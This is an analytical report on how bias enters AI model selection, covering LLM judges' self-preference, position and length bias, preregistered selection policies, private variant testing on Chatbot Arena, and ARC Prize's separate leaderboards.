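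The measure uses only criteria that an answer failed. *O*(*J*, *G*) is the share of model *G*'s failures that judge *J* wrongly marks as passes, and the ratio compares the judge's own failures with those of unrelated models:

$$R_J = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A judge that passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. If it passed 15% of both, it would be lenient, but its ratio would be 1. The table gives the ratios of six of the judges, including those for HealthBench, a test of medical advice that a program cannot mark.

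| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1 on IFEval, but only two of those ratios were statistically distinguishable from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was not one of them, since its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is much stronger, and most judges there had ratios clearly above 1.

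GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 but was still the most accurate judge of code, giving the right verdict on 97% of the criteria. A judge that wrongly passed 2% of its own failures and 0.1% of everyone else's would also have a ratio of 20, yet it would rarely be wrong. Both the ratio and the number of wrong verdicts matter to a buyer.

GPT-5's failures might also be harder to spot, because a model that programs well tends to fail only on difficult tests. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three hardest groups. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 5.97 to 1.13 in the hardest group, with an interval that includes 1, so difficulty may account for much of its apparent bias there.

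A model's favouritism can vary by task. On HealthBench, Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to pass its own failed answers than those of unrelated models (a ratio below 1), but on code it was more likely to. Llama 4 Scout, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smallest Qwen model also had ratios clearly below 1 on HealthBench. The supplier therefore can't assume that a judge with a good record on medical advice will grade answers about tariffs fairly.

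Pombal and colleagues then calculated how much the bias changes final scores on HealthBench, after subtracting each judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points too high on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 scored itself between 4 and 5 points too high. A comparison between two models depends on the gap between their scores, so the errors in both scores matter. Gemma 3 4B also scored GPT-5 about 12.5 points too low, so the gap between the two was off by about 23 points. GPT-5 also overrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2 points, so the gap between itself and Claude was off by less than 3.

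"Too many" means more than a majority vote of five AI judges would have given. No doctors checked these verdicts, and a bias shared by most of the five judges would go unnoticed. All five also came from model families being tested, which Pombal and colleagues expect to make self-preference look smaller than it is.

Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about communication or referring people to emergency care than on those about accuracy. It was stronger, too, on negative criteria, which take marks away when an answer does something wrong. The supplier's rubric has one negative criterion, which takes marks away for promising a refund the company doesn't owe, and a related judge might overlook such a promise.

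On IFEval, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without removing it, and was at least as accurate as each judge alone. The judges' accuracy mattered more to this improvement than the variety of their families. Rotating the judges is another way to cancel their biases. Judges showed much more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics, perhaps because a pairwise comparison puts the judge's own answer beside another model's.

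### Three judges and three winners

Newer models also favour their families, sometimes far more strongly. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 compare answers to 500 cases from *UXBench*, a test built from conversations with a Chinese AI assistant. The table leaves out ties.

| Candidates | GPT-5.2 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge |
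|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 80.6%, Gemini 19.2% | GPT 13.2%, Gemini 83.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 against Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT 83.2%, Claude 16.6% | not tested | GPT 57.8%, Claude 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | Gemini 81.2%, Claude 15.0% | Gemini 74.2%, Claude 24.4% |

The GPT and Gemini judges each gave their own family a large majority, so a buyer who used either judge alone would have seen a decisive win for that judge's family. Gemini's share against GPT-5.1 was 19.2% with the GPT judge and 83.8% with the Gemini judge. Whatever the correct share was, at least one judge was wrong by 32 points or more.

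Claude Opus 4.7 preferred the rival family in every comparison, and Hong and colleagues conclude that it underrates its own family. But one judge's results can't separate its bias from the quality of the candidates, so different judges need to be compared on the same pair. The Claude judge gave Claude Opus 4.7 41.2% against GPT-5.1, while the GPT judge gave it only 16.6%. Against Gemini, the Claude judge gave Claude 24.4% and the Gemini judge gave it 15.0%. These differences don't prove that Claude favours its family either, because the other judge was always related to the opponent. The experiment lacks a neutral judge for each pair, which the three untested cells in the table would have supplied.

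Hong and colleagues prefer a judge they trained on about 17,000 conversations in which users showed whether they liked the answer. It rated 57.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers as good, 44.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 37.1% of GPT-5.1's. If that ranking is right, the Gemini judge chose the right winner both times, and the GPT judge chose the wrong one.

However, this judge is built on Hunyuan 3, a model from Tencent, where most of the team work, and an earlier version of Hunyuan 3 was one of the candidates. The judge ranked that version in the middle, which is reassuring but is again row-wise evidence. Five people saw only 30 pairs of answers, and 83.3% of the time they preferred the answer the judge had rated as good.

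### How much of the effect is uncertainty

Much of the earlier evidence for self-preference comes from counting how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a weakness in this measure. A model that got a maths problem wrong is likely to be a poor judge of other answers to it. It may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, and it would then be just as likely to vote for another model's wrong answer.

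Their control tests this directly. Suppose the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model. They record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace it with a third model's answer to the same question, which is also worse than the reference, and record the probability again. Self-preference is the difference:

$$\Delta = P(\text{votes for its own worse answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's worse answer})$$

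On a set of maths problems, Qwen 2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 32.9% of the time, but this doesn't indicate favouritism, because it voted for other models' wrong answers 4.7 points more often.

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues calculate that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the control, and about half of the earlier results lose statistical significance. They don't dispute that self-preference exists, and some models, including the larger Qwen models, continued to favour themselves on several kinds of task.

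The 10.4% figure understates the remaining bias because it compares a difference with a voting rate. Suppose a judge votes for its own worse answers 60% of the time and for other models' worse answers 40% of the time. By this calculation, the control explains two thirds of the self-preference, but a judge that gives its own bad answers a 20-point advantage is no use for choosing between itself and a rival. Zero is also the wrong baseline, since an unbiased judge that guessed would vote for its own worse answer half the time.

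The control is also limited because it only requires that both answers lost to the reference, so one may be much worse than the other. GPT-4 preferred other models' inferior news summaries to its own by about 18 points on one dataset, but the other models included Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, which are newer and may have written better summaries. Stricter matching gave similar results overall, with more statistical error. The judges were also mostly older models, and on the subjective tasks, AI judges decided which answers were worse.

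The criticism applies most strongly to studies that report only how often a judge votes for itself. It applies less to Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which already compares a judge's mistakes about its own answers with its mistakes about other models' answers. The column-wise statistic is more vulnerable, because a judge that guessed would give every family 50%. Yi's judge gave Yi 49.7%, so Yi's lift might come from a judge too unsure to mark down a weak family. Guessing can't explain Gemma's lift, because Gemma's judge gave Gemma more than half the points and the other judges gave it less than half.

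*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers of equal quality. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores out of 10 were within 0.25 points of each other. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline taken from comparisons that didn't involve its own answers. They found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased.

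Their definition of equal quality is looser than it appears. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. Three human experts sorted some of the closest answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic method for 79.8% of pairs. Some of the measured bias may therefore be real differences in quality.

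Asking a judge to reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues had models reason step by step before voting, self-preference fell in some cases but rose in others, particularly among Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't reduce it on IFEval. Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31.5% on average by having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time. The supplier could adopt that method by changing its prompt, but most of the bias would remain.

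### Position, length and style

A judge can also favour a candidate for reasons unrelated to its family, such as the order of the answers. The judges in Awuni and colleagues' experiment chose the answer shown first 77.8% of the time. If the supplier's software always shows A before B, perhaps because it sorts them alphabetically, two equally good models would look about 218 Elo points apart. If the order is random, the bias favours neither model, but it adds noise and can hide a real lead.

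Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders reveals position bias. If a judge picks its preferred answer with the same probability *p* regardless of order, the chance that its two verdicts disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's judge disagreed with itself on 78.8% of pairs, so ordinary inconsistency can't explain the result. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would disagree with itself that often.

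Counting pairs as ties when the verdict reversed after the answers swapped places cancels the position bias, but it also discards any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the average family lift was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues don't present 21.1 as a corrected estimate, because Qwen's judge changed its verdict less often than Gemma's and so has more weight in that average.

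Length bias favours whichever candidate writes more. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found that longer answers got higher scores. That link almost vanished once they controlled for human scores, so people had rated the longer answers higher too. But verbosity or repetition was the main fault in 34.3% of the disliked answers that Hong and colleagues examined. A judge that rewards length would help the wordier candidate most where customers want a short reply.

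Style bias is harder to separate from family preference. If a judge likes bullet points and candidate A's family uses them often, the judge favours A just as it would if it preferred A's family. It would also favour an unrelated candidate that used bullet points, and comparing its verdicts with those of judges from other families wouldn't expose the bias if they liked bullet points too. Awuni and colleagues found that overall similarity of style didn't predict a judge's support, but their measure didn't isolate features such as lists and headings.

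The supplier can test for this by putting both candidates' answers into the same plain format and grading them again. If A's lead disappears, the judge was rewarding the layout. Whether that is bias depends on the stated purpose, because customers reading a meter may find a list of steps easier to follow.

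## Publishing the selection policy before the results are known

A selection policy sets out in writing who compares which models, on what criteria, and how the results lead to a choice. Publishing it makes it hard to change the rules unnoticed, as the energy supplier's project manager did when she saw B win and raised the weight on accuracy until A won. If the supplier publishes a weight of 70% in October, she can still change it in November, but her directors and both developers will see the change.

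A vague policy, such as a promise to buy "the most suitable model, considering accuracy and cost", would let the supplier buy either model. The supplier therefore has to specify, before seeing the results, every choice that could change which model wins.

| What to fix | What the supplier might write | What it could otherwise do after seeing the results |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | A and B, in the versions on sale on 1 November | Swap in a newer version of its favourite |
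| Criteria and weights | Accuracy 70%, cost 30%, with cost scored against a £40,000 monthly budget | Change the weight to 75% or the budget to £80,000 |
| Harness | The same retrieval software for both, and two days of prompt tuning for each | Keep tuning the loser's prompts |
| Graders | Two named judges unrelated to either model, with each pair in both orders | Drop the judge that disagrees |
| Attempts | One answer per question, three full runs, and the average of all three | Rerun the test until A wins |
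| Exclusions | Drop a question only if the supplier's files can't answer it, and decide this before reading any answers | Drop questions that A got wrong |
| Ties | If the 95% interval for the gap in total score includes zero, buy the cheaper model | Treat a tiny lead as decisive when it suits |
| Changes | Date each change, give the reason, and record who had already seen which results | Edit the rules silently |

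A selection policy should fix the number of runs as well as the criterion, though the number is easy to forget. If models A and B are equally good, A has a 50% chance of winning a single run but an 87.5% chance of winning at least one of three, so an evaluator who favors A could rerun the comparison and report only a win. Choosing the criterion after seeing the results would give A a similar advantage.

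### Publishing, registering or sealing the plan

A published policy covers every comparison until the evaluator amends it, while a preregistration covers one test in more detail, down to the statistical analysis. An outside registry gives the preregistration a date that the evaluator can't alter.

A registration date is useful only if it comes before the evaluator learned the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, has a protocol on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and lists where its analysis departed from that protocol, which is good practice. The audit reports that the protocol was registered before the preprint went online, but that would also be true of a plan written after all the results were in.

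A cryptographic hash lets the supplier commit to a plan without revealing it, which is useful if the plan contains the test questions. The supplier runs the file through a public function such as SHA-256, which turns a document of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a weight in the plan from 70% to 75% would produce a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan that produces the same string. The supplier sends the string to both developers before the test and releases the file afterwards. The developers then run the function on the file and check that the strings match.

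The supplier should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a developer who guessed the rest of the wording could try every likely weight until the hash matched. A hash also doesn't prove that there was only one plan. A supplier could hash one plan favouring A and another favouring B, then reveal whichever it liked, so it has to register every hash in one place and reveal all the plans.

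### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The voting site Chatbot Arena had a public policy that still left developers a lot of freedom. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unnamed variants of a model before release, saw the scores, and published only the best one. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

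They also found that Arena had, without notice, almost stopped including 205 of the 243 public models in comparisons, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models, which anyone can download. These removals can distort the rankings of the remaining models, because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on shared opponents to link models, and those links weaken or break if too many opponents disappear.

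Some models also appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Each appearance can give the developer another user question to learn from. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants of their own instead of one, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

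Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, and they say their frustrations there led to the study. That is a reason to check their interpretation carefully. The count of 27 seems reliable, because Arena's operator disputed much else in the study but not that number.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer submits *N* identical copies of a model whose true rating is μ. Each copy gets a slightly different rating, because different users vote on it, and these random errors have a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected rating of the best copy is

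$$E[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma$$

where *c* depends only on the number of copies. It is 0 for one copy and rises slowly after that. The Arena ratings in the study had 95% intervals of about 20 points either way, so σ was about 10 points.

| Identical copies tested | *c* | Expected gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 points |
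| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 points |

If a developer tests 27 copies of a model with a true rating of 1,200, the best copy should score about 1,220. A rival that submits a better model, with a true rating of 1,210, only once will finish behind that copy about four times in five.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

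Variants of a new model usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the real share of the lead is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With τ at 15 points and σ at 10, the best of 27 variants would score about 36 points above the average. About 11 of those points would be luck, which new votes would remove. The other 25 would remain because the chosen variant is better, at least by the taste of Arena's users.

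### What Arena disputed

LMArena, the site's operator (now called Arena), argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that private testing barely affects the ranking. By its analysis, a developer that tests 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrinks towards zero as more users vote. That estimate is plausible. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, σ is about 6 points, so the formula gives a gain of 14 for 50 identical copies, and somewhat less if some votes are ties.

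An 11-point difference is very small for a buyer, since it means winning 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. It matters more to a developer that wants to announce first place, because four other models fell within a 17-point range.

LMArena also rejected a simulation that appeared to show a gain of 100 points or more, because the result depended on a spread in quality that the researchers had chosen. The study gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, and elsewhere about 50 points for 20 variants. These gains would need spreads of about 65 and 27 points respectively. The criticism is fair, because neither spread comes from Arena's data.

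The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the test with identical copies. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so chance could explain the difference between the copies' scores. That's true, and the calculation above assumes it. A developer that can see both scores and publish only the higher one benefits from that chance difference.

How quickly the advantage disappears depends on which votes count. Arena used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so its first public score could be based entirely on the votes that had led the developer to choose it. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones halves the part of the lead that came from luck, while counting only the new votes removes that part immediately.

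LMArena replied to the fairness criticism that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies just build more models. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, so a developer reading the old rules could have missed a practice that its competitors were using.

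### Llama 4 Maverick and the current rules

In April 2025, LMArena's users questioned the score of a model that Meta had entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". LMArena said that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison (2025)). It also said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the version that people could download, and changed its rules. A stricter rule on versions, like the supplier's, would have left no room for differing interpretations.

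Arena updated its policy again on 30 April 2026. A developer can now get a score for an unreleased model on the public leaderboard, but it has to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, promise publicly to do so within two weeks of the score, and give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can test the public version. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 allowed only models that were already available.

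The study had recommended five changes, and the current policy adopts only some of them.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive the results of unreleased models privately |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Every developer may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
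| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire models that are unavailable, out of date, or worse and dearer than others |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually an equal chance for every public model, with extra comparisons for new and leading ones |
| List every model that Arena removes | A public list of retired models |

A developer can therefore still test 27 variants and release only the best. Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes" after release. It doesn't say how many are enough, though its 2025 reply promised 2,000 when more than ten variants were in testing at once. The policy also doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried. With that number, readers could estimate the inflation from the formula.

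Arena also keeps a log of changes to its methods, which is good practice. But the log's start date is September in the September 2025 policy and July in the current one.

### Fixing the plan before the model exists

Preregistration works well in a drug trial because the patients' results don't exist yet. But anyone can query a released AI model within minutes, so the supplier could run its test in private, find rules under which model A wins, and then register those rules.

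Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to reduce p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives the desired result) among researchers who use language models to label data. A researcher develops the prompt and settings on current models, registers them along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released. The rule has to be exact enough for an outsider to apply, for example by naming model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

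The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when AI had presumably written none. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories, which was the later day in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher might want to show that AI writes many reviews, or that a diet works. The team tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings, and counted a combination as a successful hack if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

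The protocol was registered on 25 March 2026 and run on six models that came out later. Grok 4.20 was the official test because it was the first of the six. Of the seven hacks that had worked on GPT-5.4, the model before it, six failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models in the series, 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries failed on the next model.

Five of the 22 combinations of task and settings passed the threshold on Grok 4.20, so a researcher who had waited for the new model and then searched would still have found a hack. Thomas and colleagues report that at least one hack worked on four of the six later models. The protection comes from committing to one combination in advance, and using a newer model isn't enough.

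Many of the hacks on the diaries were probably luck, so that result needs some caution. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. On the diaries, 44 of the 184 combinations of model and settings that gave valid answers passed the threshold, or 24%. Settings that passed on one model also passed on the next 27% of the time. Searching the current model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next one, which is what the protocol needs, but there was little real manipulation to carry over. The reviews are a better test. Only 12% of combinations passed there, but settings that had passed once passed again 26% of the time.

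The method still worked fairly well when the team tried smarter ways of cheating. If a researcher registered whichever combination had the strongest effect on the latest model, or had worked most often before, at least 60% of hacks still failed. When all the models came from one developer, at least 50% failed, though there were few such cases. Real effects in the diaries appeared on the next model about as often as they did in a repeat with the same model. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days.

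Both tasks consisted of 100 yes-or-no questions, and neither involved choosing a model to buy. The supplier also can't wait for an unreleased candidate if it needs one of the two on sale. Instead, it can register its rules and then test both models on the first 400 questions that customers send afterwards. Neither the manager nor the developers could have tried those questions in advance. However, they would all come from one season, so a test in January would include too many questions about heating bills. Collecting them over several months would fix this but delay the purchase.

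### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should report when they test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Much of its checklist matches the supplier's policy, including the exact model version, the number of test items, how people or AI graded the answers, and the number of runs. Under the checklist, developers should also state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must say whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results, either publicly or with a credible third party.

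Depositing the plan with a third party suits tests whose details could help an attacker. In an example invented by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells British and American government institutes beforehand that a model will move to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. The developer may revise an interpretation later if it acknowledges the change. But as the criterion is worded, a developer that admits it registered nothing also appears to get full credit. The standard concerns how well developers report their tests, so a poor test could still score well if it is well described.

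*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes preregistration in a broader framework based on 52 papers. Its public database covers 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. The database has a field for a link to a preregistration, but it was empty for every benchmark. That doesn't prove that nobody preregisters evaluations, because most of the database's information comes from existing sources that may not record such links, and the team leaves it to separate registries to record commitments made before a test.

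Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results were reported without at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. When a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the developers had supplied none of these settings, while the outside evaluators had supplied 16.6% of them. Without knowing the settings, a reader can't check whether an evaluator followed a plan.

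### Stated factors in public procurement

Public buyers have more experience with binding themselves in advance. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchases by US federal agencies. According to SamSearch's summary, *FAR 15.305*, the codified regulation allows agencies to rate competing proposals only on factors stated in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. One agency's supplement to the FAR, which CustomsMobile's *2015.304 Evaluation factors* reproduces, also requires the solicitation to state any numerical weights the agency uses.

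Virtually all agencies have since adopted a rewritten version of the regulation, the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). They did so through "class deviations", which let an agency depart from the codified text. The Department of Commerce (2025) set 15 January 2026 for its own switch, covering all 53 parts. Agencies must still state their evaluation factors, because Congress put that duty in statute. OPM, the federal personnel office, lists the statutory provisions on evaluation factors among those that the new text on negotiated contracts retains. A proposal to make the new text permanent came out on 18 September 2026, with comments due by 19 October and no date for a final rule.

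The overhaul gives officials more freedom in negotiations. Agencies used to negotiate with all of the most highly rated bidders, but under the new wording OPM describes, the contracting officer decides which proposals are "best suited for further negotiation". The officer may also negotiate further with just one bidder. An official who can't add a new factor after reading the bids can still favour a bidder by giving it another chance to improve its offer. The supplier could do the same by telling only A's developer about its model's early mistakes.

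Federal bidders can also enforce the rule by filing a protest if they lose because of an unstated factor, which gives them a strong incentive to look for one. A private supplier's policy lacks this protection unless the supplier shows the losing developer how it scored both models and lets the developer challenge the result.

### The argument for publication

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

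1. Evaluator bias needs discretion after the results are known.
2. Publishing the policy in advance removes that discretion.
3. Publishing the policy in advance therefore reduces evaluator bias.

The first premise is too strong, because an evaluator can write bias into the policy. The supplier could announce in October that a judge from A's family will grade every answer. It could then follow its rules exactly and still give A the same undeserved advantage as before. Publication can reduce only the bias that enters after the rules are fixed.

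Even so, publication lets people object to a slanted policy while it's still easy to change. The supplier could send a draft to both developers two weeks before the test and answer their comments in writing. B's developer would probably notice the related judge. Each developer will ask for criteria that favour its own model, so the supplier has to consider their reasons and not simply compromise between their requests. The supplier can check a reason such as the £4 cost of a phone call against the call centre's accounts, whoever raises it.

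The second premise depends on how precise the policy is and whether anyone checks it. Arena's rules were public for over a year before the dispute, but they didn't explicitly cover multiple variants, and Meta and Arena interpreted them differently. An evaluator can also follow its policy exactly and still hide the test. If B is winning, the supplier could abandon the comparison, write a new policy, and start again. The supplier should therefore announce each comparison before starting it and promise to publish the result. Arena already does this for public models. Once it starts testing one, it will finish the test and release the score.

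An evaluator could also misuse preregistration by privately registering 20 plans and showing only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicates and that the Open Science Framework makes every registration public after a set period. Both measures help only if the evaluator uses a single registry under its own name.

The conclusion also assumes that publication causes no new problems, but developers can train for criteria they know. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions that resembles Arena's. When the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far a model would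 rise on Arena itself. The objection is correct, but the supplier also plans to use a few hundred fixed questions and AI judges, so the result may apply better to the supplier's test than to Arena.

Training a model to meet the published criteria does no harm if the criteria match what the buyer wants. If B's developer responds to the policy by making B better at explaining electricity bills, the supplier benefits. The supplier loses only if B learns to score well without improving, for example by copying a phrase that the rubric rewards.

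The usual answer is to publish the rules and keep the questions secret. The supplier can tell developers that 30% of the questions concern tariffs and that a wrong tariff costs two points, without showing them any questions. It can also publish a hash of the question file to prove later that it didn't change the questions after seeing the answers. But a developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question during the test, so the supplier should use each set for only one comparison, or get a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions favour A until the supplier releases them.

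Old rules can also become unfair when new models work differently. Suppose the policy limits each model to 500 words per question, including any reasoning before the answer. A new version of B might use all 500 words on reasoning and give the customer no answer. B would fail because of a limit the supplier set to control costs, even if it would have answered correctly and cheaply with 600 words.

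The supplier can handle this with a dated amendment, as long as it applies the new limit to both models and runs both again. It should publish the results under the old and new rules. If the same model wins both times, the amendment didn't affect the choice. If the winner changes, the choice depends on whether the amendment was justified, and someone who already knows that it helps B is badly placed to judge that. The supplier could ask a person who hasn't seen the scores to decide whether the limit should change. Amendments are also less reassuring when there are many of them, because few readers will check them all for signs that the results influenced the plan. Lu and colleagues logged 147 in their study of scoring rules.

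## Keeping rankings separate instead of merging them

An evaluator can follow its published policy and still hide a bias by averaging results. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 won 80.6% of its comparisons with Gemini 3.1 Pro when GPT-5.2 was the judge, and 13.2% when Gemini was. The average is 46.9%, which looks like a close contest, although neither judge's results were close. Buyers will suspect the judges if they see both figures, but the average alone gives them no reason to.

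The energy supplier could keep five things apart.

| Separate | What the supplier would do | Bias this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Rank the models once for accuracy, once for safety and once for cost | Weights that someone chose to help a candidate |
| Graders | Publish one ranking for each human or LLM judge | A judge's preference for its own family |
| Test conditions | Rank the models in identical software, then again with each developer's own settings | A harness that suits one candidate |
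| Sources | List its own measurements apart from scores that developers report | Reruns, familiar questions and other choices by the seller |
| People | Have one team rank the models and someone else choose | A ranking adjusted to fit a choice already made |

When two rankings disagree, the supplier still has to find out why. If model A ranks first with one judge and last with another, the first judge may favour A or the second may favour A's rivals.

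### ARC Prize's two leaderboards

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, separates most of these things. Its test ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level is scored by dividing the human number of moves by the model's and squaring the result, with a maximum of 100%. A model that takes 20 moves where the human baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level.

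ARC Prize keeps two separate leaderboards. For the verified one, it runs the test itself on unpublished games. The community one accepts self-reported scores, mostly on public tasks. In July 2026, three entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reported between 99% and 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Anthropic's model had the highest verified score that month, 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A single list would have put all three community entries about 70 points ahead of it.

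ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the hidden ones, but builders can study them and write software to suit. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The community scores may well be accurate, but they measure performance on games that builders could prepare for.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires staff and board members to disclose any interest in a developer, such as shares or a job offer, and to stay out of decisions about testing that developer's models or publishing the results. Developers help pay for the work. ARC Prize announced five AI labs as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3, but says donors get no access to the hidden tasks and no influence over methods or timing. A panel of three academics reviews the policy but doesn't check every result.

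ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than that. Yet all twelve runs that ARC Prize published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791. There may be a good reason, but the policy should state the exception. A developer whose model ARC Prize had declined to test because of its cost could fairly ask why Astra was treated differently.

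### One model in two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 62.7% comes from its Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to keep. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations (compaction). The higher score therefore measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory system.

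| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

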